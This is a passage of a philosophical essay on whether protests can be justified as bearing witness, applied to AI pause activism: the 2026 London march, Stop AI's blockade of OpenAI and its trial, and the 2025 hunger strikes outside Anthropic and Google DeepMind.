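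His own explanation is that a protester can dissociate herself from a wrong she cannot stop. Suppose the committee of a tennis club starts turning away Muslim applicants, and a member knows she will lose any vote about it. If she keeps paying her subscription and says nothing, the committee still acts on her behalf. By objecting or resigning, she changes that, even if the committee keeps its policy.

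Adams tests a similar idea on a harder case. In June 1940 the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, an opponent of Hitler, was in a café when the loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Nazi salute and whispered to his startled friend to do the same, because they would now have to take risks for other things, but not for that salute. He later joined a conspiracy against Hitler, and the Nazis executed him for it. Adams does not condemn the salute, but he thinks refusing to give it would also have been admirable, even though it would have achieved nothing.

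Honesty does not explain this, because few people would admire someone who refused to escape from the Nazis on forged papers on the grounds that forgery is a kind of lie. Adams concludes that what matters is being *for* good things and *against* bad ones, and that people can take such sides mostly because they have words and symbols. A dog can be gentle, but it cannot oppose cruelty in general. Someone who hides her opposition for long enough may begin to wonder whether she is still opposed.

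Dissociation makes most sense for someone who already has a tie to the wrong. *Moral Complicity*, a 2003 dissertation at Rice University, describes complicity as conduct that expressively aligns a person with somebody else's wrongdoing. An engineer at an AI company risks this, and perhaps an investor does too, but a pensioner who has never used a chatbot has little to dissociate herself from. She can still be against the AI race in Adams's sense, but she can't claim that silence would have made her part of it.

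Using AI complicates a protester's position. Enikos reports that at the San Francisco protest of 14 November 2026, a former software engineer named Zack M. Davis carried a placard he had made with the help of AI. It showed humanoid figures representing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini walking away from a race. He called today's technology really clever and said that only a treaty could save the world. His position is consistent, because he objects to building much more powerful systems, not to using the present ones. But he would have trouble saying that he marched so as to have no part in the industry.

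### Why conviction has to show itself

*Reply to Critics* (Brownlee 2015) gives a stricter account of sincere moral conviction. A person must act consistently with her conviction as far as she can, judge other people by the same standard, not evade the consequences of holding it, and be willing to discuss her reasons with others.

The last two requirements turn a belief into something like witness, and Brownlee derives them from the others. If a woman believes it is wrong for anyone to feed sweets to a baby, sees a parent doing it, and says nothing, her judgement of other people has no practical force. So judging universally involves speaking. Someone who drops her principle whenever it brings hardship is not acting consistently, so consistency involves accepting hardship. Brownlee's model is Thomas More in Robert Bolt's play *A Man for All Seasons*, who resigns his office and eventually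 accepts execution because he cannot support making Henry VIII head of the Church of England.

Hill objects that More could have been just as sincere if he had kept quiet and got away with it. Brownlee replies that he would then have been more committed to his family than to his view about the Church. But in the notes to Hill's *Conscientious Conviction and Conscience* (2016), the hypothetical More conceals his view to protect only himself. It still seems possible that he sincerely holds the view he conceals.

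Delmas (2015), in *False Convictions and True Conscience*, adds the case of Soviet dissidents, who risked the gulag if they spoke. Brownlee's theory can excuse their silence because it allows the reasons for speaking to be outweighed when speaking is too burdensome. Delmas answers that a conviction could then meet Brownlee's requirement without anyone hearing of it, although the requirement was meant to make sincerity visible to others.

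Brownlee's conditions therefore work better as evidence of conviction than as a definition of it. Observers can't read a protester's mind, but they can see whether she gives reasons, answers questions and stays at some personal sacrifice. This evidence is imperfect. William Smith, another of Brownlee's critics, points out that protesters may restrain themselves to win sympathy, and Brownlee concedes that an insincere protester who behaves exactly like a sincere one will get the same treatment.

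Delmas also separates conviction from conscience. A conviction can be sincere and badly mistaken, whereas conscience, in her sense, is a set of moral skills that help a person respond well to a complicated situation. She warns that people easily mistake conviction for conscience because the two feel alike to the person who has the conviction. So a campaigner who has given up her job and savings has shown that she believes what she says about AI, which is worth knowing but is not evidence that she is right.

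### "Not in My Name"

On 15 February 2003, an estimated 1.5 million people marched through London against the invasion of Iraq. The invasion began the next month, and British troops took part. Spiked's *The Iraq War protest* (2023) quotes Andrew Murray, a senior member of the coalition that organised the march, as conceding that "we were completely ignored". If a march that big can fail so completely, 300 people protesting in King's Cross may question the point of being there.

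Parry (2023), in *What's the Point of Protest?*, argues that the march was still worthwhile for the reason expressed in its best-known slogan, "Not in My Name". In Parry's view, the government was using British people to justify the invasion by saying that the war would protect them, and the marchers publicly refused to be used in this way. Parry disagrees with a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Saturday* who sneers at the slogan as the complaint of a fussy consumer.

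Parry explains the idea with a city government that plans to evict people from their homes and build a shopping centre, on the grounds that it will bring jobs for the young. Tammy and Gina both think the evictions are wrong. Tammy is middle-aged, and her pension fund has invested in the centre. She can move her pension elsewhere, which Parry thinks protects her integrity. Gina is young and unemployed and has no money in the centre, but the government is using the interests of people like her to justify the evictions. She can withdraw from that justification by saying publicly that she does not want people evicted for her sake, which Parry calls moral divestment.

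Tena Thau, another philosopher at the same university, replied in a post that the LSE published the following month. She agrees that failed protests can be worthwhile, but for more ordinary reasons. They might have succeeded, they may be part of a movement that succeeds, and they can show support that the victims value. She does not accept that avoiding complicity has any value in itself. In her view, people join boycotts because boycotts work, and joining one that everyone knew in advance had no chance might feel good but would have no moral significance.

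Thau also thinks that Parry has misread the slogan. In her view, it meant that the marchers had a special responsibility to stop the war because their own government was waging it. She acknowledges one piece of contrary evidence. The American group Not in Our Name, in its Statement of Conscience, rejected any suggestion that the wars were "in our name or for our welfare", which is close to Parry's reading. But she finds her own reading supported in the rest of the group's statements. Her most serious worry is complacency. She says the marchers' integrity "means nothing" next to the fact that the peace movement faded after 2003 and the war killed more than 300,000 people.

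Parry's example of the hopeless boycott is less decisive than she suggests, because Bonhoeffer's salute suggests the opposite. Refusing to salute would have been admirable even though it had no chance of weakening Hitler. The cases may differ because Bonhoeffer performed the salute himself, while a boycotter's money would be only a tiny part of a large market. If so, Parry's argument is strongest for Tammy, whose savings are in the project, and weaker for Gina. Gina gains something by speaking, but probably not very much.

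A small gain may be enough to justify a lawful march, because the march imposes so little on anyone else. But Thau is clearly right that such a gain can't excuse a marcher from further effort.

Parry's argument fits the AI race quite well. Company leaders often justify building more powerful systems by citing the diseases that AI might cure. A woman with an incurable illness could join a march to say that nobody should risk everyone's life for her sake. However, she would be refusing only to have the risk taken in her own name, and her protest would not entitle her to speak for another patient who may want the cure as soon as possible.

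### Does a witness need an audience?

Testimony in court is always given to somebody. If protest is testimony in the same sense, a protest that nobody notices has failed, and bearing witness has its own standard of success, which is to be heard and understood.

Whether a witness needs an audience depends on what the witness is trying to do. *Civil Disobedience in a Constitutional Democracy* discusses a young man who secretly evades the draft to avoid complicity in an evil war. He can achieve his purpose in private, whereas a protester cannot. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company has likewise refused to take part in its work, even if she tells no one why. But someone who wants to tell the public a truth needs some of the public to hear it. Someone expressing solidarity needs to reach the people they support, and someone leaving a record needs a reader, who may come fifty years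 later.

Being heard is a fairly easy condition to meet. If 2,000 people walk past the woman outside OpenAI, one in ten reads her placard, and half of those understand it, she has testified to 100 people. But such a modest goal would not justify blocking the door.

Being understood is harder, and disruptive protests often do badly at it. In *Expert Report*, written for a Canadian court trying two climate activists, Brownlee (2023) accepts that protesters may sometimes go limp or refuse to disperse when the police arrive, but warns that this can drown out the moral appeal of their cause. An employee who can't get to her desk may learn only that some people in the lobby are angry. If organisers describe a blockade as witness, it is fair to ask how many of the people they kept out could later say what the protest was about.

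Adams allows that we can express our loyalties "to others or to ourselves", so even a protester whom nobody hears would count as a witness. It is then hard to say how she differs from someone who sits at home disapproving of OpenAI.

Brownlee imagines Thomas More banished alone to a desert island, and says that his convictions are still sincere if he would defend them openly given the chance. This test works for sincerity, but it is too easy to pass as a test of witness, because nearly anyone can believe that she would speak out if she were in the right place.

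A better test of witness is whether the protester has put herself where other people could see her and hold her to what she says. In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Flanigan counts the White Rose among the failed protests that were worthwhile. Its members distributed anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich in 1942, and the Nazis killed them. If the police had seized every pamphlet before anyone read it, the group would still have borne witness, because its members wrote for readers and risked their lives to reach them. If they had written the same words only in a diary, they would have recorded a private conviction without bearing witness. A witness therefore has to make a genuine attempt to reach people. If the attempt fails, she is still a witness, but she can't claim credit for having informed the public.

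### Conviction and responsibility

In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted two ways of acting in politics. A person who follows an ethic of conviction does what she believes is right and leaves the results to God. If they turn out badly, she blames the world or other people's stupidity. Weber's example was a revolutionary trade unionist who is unmoved when shown that his strike will strengthen the reactionaries and leave his own class worse off. A person who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the results she could have foreseen.

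An AI protester can treat a foreseeable harm as someone else's responsibility. She does this if a friendly legislator tells her that next week's march will make a pause in AI development look like a fringe demand, and she replies that the truth must be told whatever happens.

People can protest as witness and still care about consequences. Weber admired the mature politician who feels responsible for consequences but at some point says, with Martin Luther, that he can do no other. Adams agrees that always putting what one's life expresses above its consequences would be selfish. Someone who loves the good will usually care more about achieving it than about making a gesture. Adams thinks that if Bonhoeffer could have ensured the success of a plot against Hitler by pretending to be a Nazi, refusing the salute would have been irresponsible. But if there was no realistic hope of resistance,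 refusing might have been the best way left to be against Nazism.

So witness is a stronger justification for protest when people can do less to prevent the harm. This is awkward for pause groups, which say that the danger is urgent but still preventable. Brownlee says that in a morally urgent situation it would be "unconscionable" to do something wholly futile while knowing it to be futile. She imagines someone throwing single buckets of water at a burning house, who might eventually put the fire out, but only after the house is gone. She uses the example to argue that slow legal methods may be inadequate in a crisis, but it also counts against a protester who chooses an ineffective method because she likes how it looks.

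Her argument leaves some room for a small protest. She thinks a person watching a child drown should at least shout for help, and a march can be a way of shouting for help. But people shout because somebody might come. Campaigners who believe AI may kill everyone, and who could be persuading legislators, aren't taking the danger seriously if they spend most of their time on gestures they think are useless.

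### Clean hands

The English philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "moral self-indulgence" for a different fault, caring more about one's own virtue than about the people one's actions affect. A woman with this fault who helps a friend thinks about how generous she is being rather than what her friend needs. Hill's sceptics suspect symbolic protesters of something like this, and so does Spiked, which calls the 2003 march a virtue signal in its headline.

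Williams did not think that everyone who refuses to do wrong, even when it would bring good results, has this fault. In an earlier essay he described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. A colleague offers George a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and advance the work faster. Williams denied that George should obviously accept. Some researchers who worry about AI face nearly the same choice when a leading company offers them a job and their friends tell them that someone less careful will take it if they don't.

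Whether a refusal is self-indulgent depends on what the person is thinking about. A researcher who keeps asking what kind of person the job would make her, rather than whether the system might kill people, is thinking about herself instead of the danger. Other people can't observe this directly, but they can look for signs. A protester probably cares too much about her own role if she would be disappointed to see two governments quietly agree to a halt without the movement's help, or if she will hold a placard for the cameras but won't spend an evening putting letters in envelopes.

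Adams has another reply to the charge of selfishness. People see each other as more than obstacles or tools. They care what their neighbours are for and against because they need to know whom they can rely on as allies. An AI researcher who privately fears her employer's plans may find it easier to say so after seeing a former colleague protesting outside. Her relief is an effect of the protest, so strictly it belongs to the contributory defence, but she could not have felt it unless he meant what his placard said.

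### Can witness fail?

If bearing witness counts as success in itself, no protest described as witness can fail, and organisers will be tempted to describe theirs that way whenever they lose. Daniel Statman's theory of honour has the same weakness.

A judge can avoid this by holding witnesses to the standards of testimony. Testimony fails most plainly when it is false. *Public Sorrows and Private Pleasures*, which takes Thoreau as its example of a man of conscience, argues that conscience looks infallible only in the abstract, since people are born with a sense of right and wrong but not with the facts they need to use it. A protester may know from conscience that nobody should gamble with everyone's life, but she can't learn from it whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a billion.

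At the November protest in San Francisco, some placards carried the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A marcher who carries one is testifying honestly if she believes the evidence shows this, whether or not she is right. If she privately puts the risk at 10 per cent, her testimony is dishonest, and as a witness she ought to carry a different placard. People might forgive exaggeration in a campaign for votes, but it is a much worse fault in someone whose whole justification is that she is telling the truth.

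Testimony can also fail if the witness won't answer questions or give her reasons, or if her method obscures her message. It can damage the cause so badly that its consequences undermine what it was meant to express, as Adams says of symbolic acts in general. An observer can check for most of these failures without knowing whether a pause ever happens. Sincerity is the exception, and the best evidence of it is still what the protester gave up or suffered by protesting.

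### What AI protesters say

AI protesters, including Michaël Trazzi's campaign and PauseAI, mostly justify protest by what it might achieve. Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley who attended the November protest, came closest to defending it as witness. She accepted that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but said that if the protesters stopped, there would be silence.

The remark makes sense as witness because it treats silence as bad in itself, regardless of who is listening. But Bravo added that if everybody kept whispering together they would make a lot of noise, which is a prediction about results. She seems to have wanted both, as Thoreau and the Greenpeace crew did. Holding both reasons is fine as long as each justifies its own part of the protest. If the noise never comes, only the first reason is left, and it still justifies speaking quietly.

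PauseAI's recruiting post for its day of international protests made a related argument, suggesting that protesting shows outsiders that people who warn of extinction mean what they say. On this view, protest that requires sacrifice is valuable as evidence of sincerity. The hunger strikers of 2025 offered much stronger evidence of this kind. But a listener who already believes the protesters are sincere learns very little from either form of protest.

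### What witness can license

The witness defence is strongest when the protester bears the burden herself, since low odds of success are a weak objection to a burden she has accepted. An engineer who resigns from an AI company may leave her team short-handed, but her colleagues had no right to her continued labour.

Delmas sets a limit on which convictions the law should accommodate. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her own life, but she may not refuse one for her child. Her belief is equally sincere in both cases, but in the second someone else would suffer for it without having agreed to. Similarly, a protester's belief that AI may kill everyone can explain why she is willing to spend a night in a cell, but it doesn't entitle her to disrupt the working day of a receptionist who doesn't share it.

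Rawls sets a similar limit on lawbreaking in a reasonably just democracy. People who justify civil disobedience have to appeal to a conception of justice that the public shares. Personal morality or religious doctrine may support the same conclusion, but it is not enough. Protesters who hold a sit-in at OpenAI therefore need an argument that the receptionist could accept as a fellow citizen, such as that no company may impose a grave risk on the public without the public's consent, rather than an appeal to their own need to be true to themselves.

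Brownlee is more sympathetic to lawbreakers, on two separate grounds. She thinks that carefully limited road blocks and sit-ins can be justified when the crisis is grave and legal methods are too slow, and this justification depends on what such actions might help to prevent. She also proposes that courts should be able to excuse some civil disobedients because of their deep convictions. To excuse an act is to blame the person less for it, without finding that she was right to do it or that others should have tolerated it. A judge could accept both arguments and treat a sincere blockader leniently, while still holding that she should not have blocked the door.

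Symbolic damage to property falls between these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars count hammering on nose cones as non-violent, because the damage is minor and clearly connected to the message. An AI protester who took a hammer to a company's server would be damaging someone else's property, and could interrupt a service that a hospital relies on. If she only wants to testify, she can smash her own laptop on the pavement outside, where just as many people will see it and she will bear the cost herself.

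## Three AI protests judged step by step

Real protests are harder to judge than invented ones, because organisers say several things at once and nobody counts the people the protests delay. The London march of February 2026, Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI in February 2025 and the hunger strikes of September 2025 placed burdens on very different people. To judge each one, we can ask who bore a burden without agreeing to it, what goal the protesters declared beforehand, and how likely they were to achieve it. We can then ask what the protest added to the larger effort, and whether it could be justified if it added nothing. The verdicts assume that the AI companies are imposing a grave and wrongful risk on everyone else.

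### The London march

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the marchers walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Meta and Google, stopping for speeches on the way. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the march with smaller groups, including Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies. The march ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups.

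The demand that chief executives publicly back a pause was aimed mainly at the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, since Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already backed one in principle. PauseAI also complained that the British government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had not even held a consultation. Neither PauseAI's press release nor Transformer's report on the day's events mentions any reply from the companies.

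The march burdened hardly anyone outside it. It briefly stopped traffic on a main road, and diners in a burger restaurant stopped eating to stare. If the traffic stop delayed 500 people by three minutes each, they lost 25 hours in total. The marchers gave far more of their own time, including one illustrator who spent six hours making a flag beforehand.

The declared goal was unlikely but not absurd, since an executive can endorse a pause without stopping anything. If there was a 5 to 20 per cent chance that the head of OpenAI or Anthropic would endorse one within a year, the movement accounts for 5 to 25 per cent of that chance, and this march accounts for a tenth of the movement's share, then the march raised the chance of an endorsement by between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 200. The simplified proportionality test counts the 25 lost hours double, as 50. Even at the low end, the march passes if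 an endorsement is worth more than 200,000 hours of people's time. That is less than a tenth of a second for each person alive, so an endorsement that made a worldwide pause even slightly more likely would probably be worth that much.

The march probably contributed more by bringing in new people. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had filled the headlines that week, but the marchers the reporter asked had not followed it. The organisers had evidently reached people who do not follow AI news. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres across Britain that weekend, also supported the march.

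Such a broad crowd sends a less precise message. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI in her speech. A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses. An executive watching could have seen that many people were unhappy, but might not have guessed that they wanted him to endorse a pause. Later turnouts don't show steady growth, so it is unclear how many of the newcomers stayed.

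Even if the march contributed nothing, the expressive defence would still cover it, because the marchers took their complaint to companies that build the systems and didn't shut anybody out. The picture-book authors and illustrators on the march may have had the most straightforward complaint. They objected that AI companies had already taken their work, and that objection didn't depend on a forecast about extinction.

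Judged as an act of witness, the march depends on what each person said. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models had anything like catastrophic capabilities but was alarmed by how fast they were improving. His testimony was honest, though weaker than the organisers'. PauseAI's press release quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. The survey question was different, so the result doesn't refute Russell, but a group that claims to bear witness should say where its figures come from.

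The march was justified. The fact most likely to reverse that verdict would be that the organisers had access beforehand to good evidence that a march like this would turn legislators against a pause. The marchers would then have been damaging their own cause, even though the drivers would still have had little to complain about.

### The blockade of OpenAI

The blockade took place almost exactly a year earlier, on 22 February 2025, at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* describes Guido Reichstadter putting a steel chain through the front door's handles and locking it. He and other members of Stop AI then sat down in front of the door.

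OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, officers told them they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused. The police detained several of them, including Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, and cut the chain.

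The offices were closed because it was a Saturday, so the employees, who would usually have the strongest complaint about being blocked from their desks, were mostly at home. The burden fell on whoever had to deal with the protesters for OpenAI, on the police, and later on the court. A chained door could also trap someone inside during a fire, although the prosecutors' account does not mention anyone being trapped or hurt.

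The trial may have taken more of other people's time than the blockade. If 12 jurors sit for five days of seven hours each, they give up 420 hours, as much as 140 employees would lose in a three-hour blockade. The protesters are only partly responsible for that, since the district attorney chose to prosecute and anyone accused of a crime may ask for a trial. But they did want a trial. KQED reports that they readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business and went to court to raise awareness of their cause.

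Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, announced through a bullhorn that the protesters would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system", and he invited everyone who agreed to join in. Nine months later, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*, Stop AI described all its actions against OpenAI as an attempt to slow the company down. By August 2026 Kaufmyn was saying she had wanted to "sound the alarm". The first aim was to stop one company, the second to slow it down, and the third only to draw attention. The blockade has to be judged by the aim Kirchner announced on the day.

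By that standard the blockade had practically no chance of success, because employees weren't coming to work on a Saturday and developers train their models in data centres that run whether or not anyone is at head office. If Stop AI picked a Saturday to spare the employees, that was considerate, but it gave up almost all of the blockade's power to delay work, which is the main advantage a blockade has over a march. The protesters still took most of the legal risk of a weekday blockade.

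The blockade's contribution came later and indirectly. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. Reichstadter credited the blockades for that. A court threw out the subpoena the following month. On the morning Kaufmyn had to appear for trial, about 20 supporters held a press conference. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that no other news outlet came in response to the press release.

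Kaufmyn's jail sentence drew much more coverage than the blockade had. Reporters as far away as Israel wrote about the 69-year-old, who they believed was the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Stop AI could have foreseen some publicity from a trial, since its event page for an earlier case shows that it already planned to put AI risk before a court. But it could not have counted on that publicity, because prosecutors often drop minor charges against peaceful protesters, and this case took about 16 months to reach a verdict.

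Markus Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, sees more value in what Kaufmyn did. Holdo (2026) argues in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt as well as a right to. He draws on the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, who thinks disruption forces people to confront injustices they would prefer to ignore. This is a good argument for some disruptive protests, but it works only if the disruption reaches the people who are ignoring the injustice. Kaufmyn protested on a Saturday, when most of them were elsewhere.

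Stop AI has since begun to change its approach. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Kaufmyn explains that the group has started demonstrating outside City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hopes to win over the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knows from her teaching days. This plan is sensible, and the group could have tried it in February 2025.

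### The necessity defence and United States v. Schoon

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue that the blockade was necessary. The necessity defence excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a more serious harm, as when a lost hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Whether the act could be expected to prevent the harm is a recurring question in the ethics of protest, and a court has to ask a similar one to decide whether the defence applies.

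The best-known American ruling on protesters who claim necessity is United States v. Schoon. In December 1989 about 30 people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American support for the government of El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the counters and walls, and obstructed the office's work. Three were convicted and appealed because the trial judge had not let them argue that they were trying to prevent bloodshed.

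The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in 1991. It required a defendant to show four things:

1. She faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one.
2. She acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. She reasonably anticipated a direct causal relationship between her conduct and the harm to be averted.
4. She had no legal alternative to breaking the law.

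The court then distinguished direct from indirect civil disobedience. Direct civil disobedience means breaking the law one objects to, or physically preventing someone from carrying it out in a particular case. Indirect civil disobedience means breaking some other law, such as the rule against obstructing a tax office. The judges held that necessity can never excuse the indirect kind. Splashing fake blood in Tucson could not stop a killing in El Salvador unless Congress, which the protesters did not control, changed its mind. The protesters could also have petitioned Congress lawfully, an alternative the court thought always exists, even if it is unlikely to work.

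This is much stricter than the contributory defence. Nearly everything a protest achieves depends on other people's decisions, so under Schoon's reasoning even a sit-in with a good chance of persuading Congress would fail. One of the three judges, Ferdinand Fernandez, agreed with the result but wasn't sure that the defence should rest only on weighing harms and benefits, rather than on what is right and proper in the circumstances. His doubt leaves a little more room for the idea that an act can be right without being effective.

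The ruling also affects whether a judge or a jury decides. According to the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, which sets out the federal rule for trial judges, defendants may put necessity to a jury only if their evidence, read as favourably to them as possible, establishes every element. A judge who finds one element missing can keep the defence from the jury.

Other courts have been more willing to hear a necessity defense. In 1987 a Massachusetts judge let the activist Abbie Hoffman, former president Jimmy Carter's daughter Amy, and 13 others argue necessity after a protest against CIA recruitment, and the jury acquitted them.

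### California's rule and the Stop AI trial

Schoon did not bind the court that tried Kaufmyn, because she faced state charges. California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires the defendant to prove that

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
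4. she actually believed that they were necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would have believed this too; and
6. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

She only has to show that each of these conditions is more likely than not to be met. The list does not include a direct causal relationship, but the fifth condition raises much the same question, because a reasonable person would find it hard to believe that an act is necessary to prevent a harm if it has no prospect of preventing it.

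Russell testified for the defence, so the jurors heard at least some expert evidence about AI. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* says that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's argument that her actions were necessary. The Israeli site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), reports that the danger she described did not persuade the jurors that breaking the law was justified. So the jurors seem to have heard the argument in some form. It is less clear whether Judge Michael Begert formally instructed them on necessity, which would have allowed them to acquit her on that ground.

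In June 2026 the jury found her guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Mishaan, the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service. She went to jail on 14 August.

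District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". Both may have read too much into it. A juror could believe everything Russell said about the danger and still convict, because the protesters could have protested legally on the pavement a few feet away, and putting a chain on a closed office was not going to prevent extinction.

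The same facts largely settle whether the blockade was morally justified. As an attempt to stop or slow OpenAI, it was not, even though it placed only a small burden on others. It could have been justified if evidence had been available to the organisers beforehand that locking that door would delay a dangerous system, but they would still have had to weigh the delay against the burden of causing it.

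If the blockade achieved nothing, the expressive defence would come closer to justifying it than to justifying a blockade on a working day, because a short sit-in at an empty office shuts out almost nobody. But once the police had offered to let them protest on the pavement, the protesters could have made the same objection to the same company without the chain. By staying, they mainly added proof that they would accept arrest.

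Kaufmyn meets most of the standards for a witness. She gave her reasons in public, let a court test them and accepted her punishment. Her message was less consistent. Before the trial she warned of a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, but from jail she told Democracy Now! about surveillance, a "fascist state", lost jobs, suicides and mass shootings. She may sincerely believe all of it, but a listener could reasonably wonder which danger the chain was meant to protest. Her willingness to go to jail could not justify locking other people's door, though locking it would have mattered more if they had been trying to use it.

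### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter began his fast outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco in September 2025. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge that AI threatens human existence, and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

In London that month, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind. They wanted Hassabis to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after about a week, and Sheremet lasted a little over two weeks. The company gave reporters a general statement about the importance of safety but made no commitment.

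The strikers bore most of the burden themselves, but some of it fell on others. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign in California. He told KQED that he was away from them because he wanted to guarantee them a future. If he had died, they would have lost their father without having any say in it, and their future would have been safer only if his death had made a catastrophe less likely. Employees who passed a starving man every morning may also have been distressed, but they could still go to work.

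Reichstadter's three demands had very different chances of success. Amodei had already signed a public statement warning of the risk of extinction, so he had largely met the demand for acknowledgement before the fast began. One man's fast was very unlikely to make him call for an end to AI development, because that would have meant giving up his company's main business. A meeting was the only new thing Reichstadter had a realistic chance of getting. It would have taken an hour of Amodei's time, but it might also have encouraged others to go on hunger strike to get a meeting.

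Trazzi and Sheremet's demand was more achievable. Nobody has shown that their strike led to Hassabis's remarks at Davos four months later, but Trazzi later made the same kind of demand at the Stop the AI Race marches.

### Testimony or pressure?

A hunger strike can be testimony, because it shows how seriously the striker takes the danger, and it can be pressure, because it threatens somebody with responsibility for a death. Most strikes are both, and the condition for ending the strike shows roughly how much of each. A striker who announces a seven-day fast and eats on the eighth day whatever happens is testifying, while one who will eat only when the company gives in is applying pressure.

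By this test, Reichstadter's fast was both an act of witness and a demand. He asked for a meeting, which a witness can reasonably want because it is a chance to be heard. But he also used the fast to demand a decision from Amodei, who he said should call for an end to AI development.

Mohandas Gandhi's fast of September 1932 shows how strong the pressure can be. He fasted in prison against a British plan to let the "untouchables", at the bottom of the Hindu caste system, elect some of their own representatives separately. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, wanted separate elections. Gandhi directly risked only his own life, but if he had died, his followers might have taken revenge on Ambedkar's people, who were poor and easy to attack. Ambedkar gave way within days, in exchange for more reserved seats, and later condemned the fast as coercion.

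No AI striker has that kind of power. If Anthropic is recklessly endangering the public, as the strikers believe, Amodei also has little right to complain that a hunger striker on the pavement troubles his conscience. The pressure does not wrong him, but it is a poor way to settle a policy. It depends on the target caring whether a stranger dies, so it works least well on the ruthless executives whom a pause group has most reason to stop.

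A fast also works equally well for any cause. A patient with an incurable disease could fast outside the same building to demand faster development, in the hope that AI will find a cure. An executive who gave in to Reichstadter because of his fast would have no good reason to refuse her. But the executive could meet both of them and listen. So a fast is a better way to ask for a hearing than to demand a particular decision.

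### When the protester may die

The risk of death falls mainly on the hunger striker, so it hardly strengthens anyone else's objection to low odds. But low odds matter much more to her own decision, because she could lose her life. If she dies on a hopeless fast, she also gives up decades in which she could have lobbied, organised and written, whereas someone who wastes an afternoon on a hopeless march can try something better next week.

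The odds change as the fast goes on. Suppose the first week carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death or lasting injury and a 1 in 50 chance of getting a meeting. The striker is then 200 times as likely to get the meeting as to be badly hurt. By the fifth week, the risk may have risen to 1 in 100, while a month of silence may have cut the chance of a meeting to 1 in 1,000. She is then ten times as likely to be badly hurt as to get the meeting. The fast has gone from a reasonable gamble to a reckless one, even though the danger from AI and her sincerity are unchanged.

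The weeks she has already suffered do not justify continuing, though she will feel that they do. Stopping is easier if she has set a limit with a doctor beforehand and announced it publicly. The limit somewhat reduces her pressure on the company, which knows it can wait, but it weakens her testimony much less, because few people still doubt the sincerity of someone they have watched go without food for ten days.

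Some hunger strikers have gained a great deal by dying. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in 1981, after 46 to 73 days without food. One of them, Bobby Sands, was elected to the British parliament during his fast. Three days after the strike ended, the government granted one of the prisoners' main demands, the right to wear their own clothes. But these men had few other ways to pressure the government from prison, and they had a large movement behind them. An AI protester can leave the pavement and start a campaign, and so far she has no such movement to make use of her death.

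Even if a fast would achieve nothing, the expressive and witness defences can justify a short one, because it expresses a much stronger objection than an afternoon's march without blocking anyone's door. These defences are less convincing for a fast to the death. Even if such a sacrifice could be proportionate to the wrong, nobody has a duty to make it, and a hunger striker who dies gives up every later chance to oppose the company.

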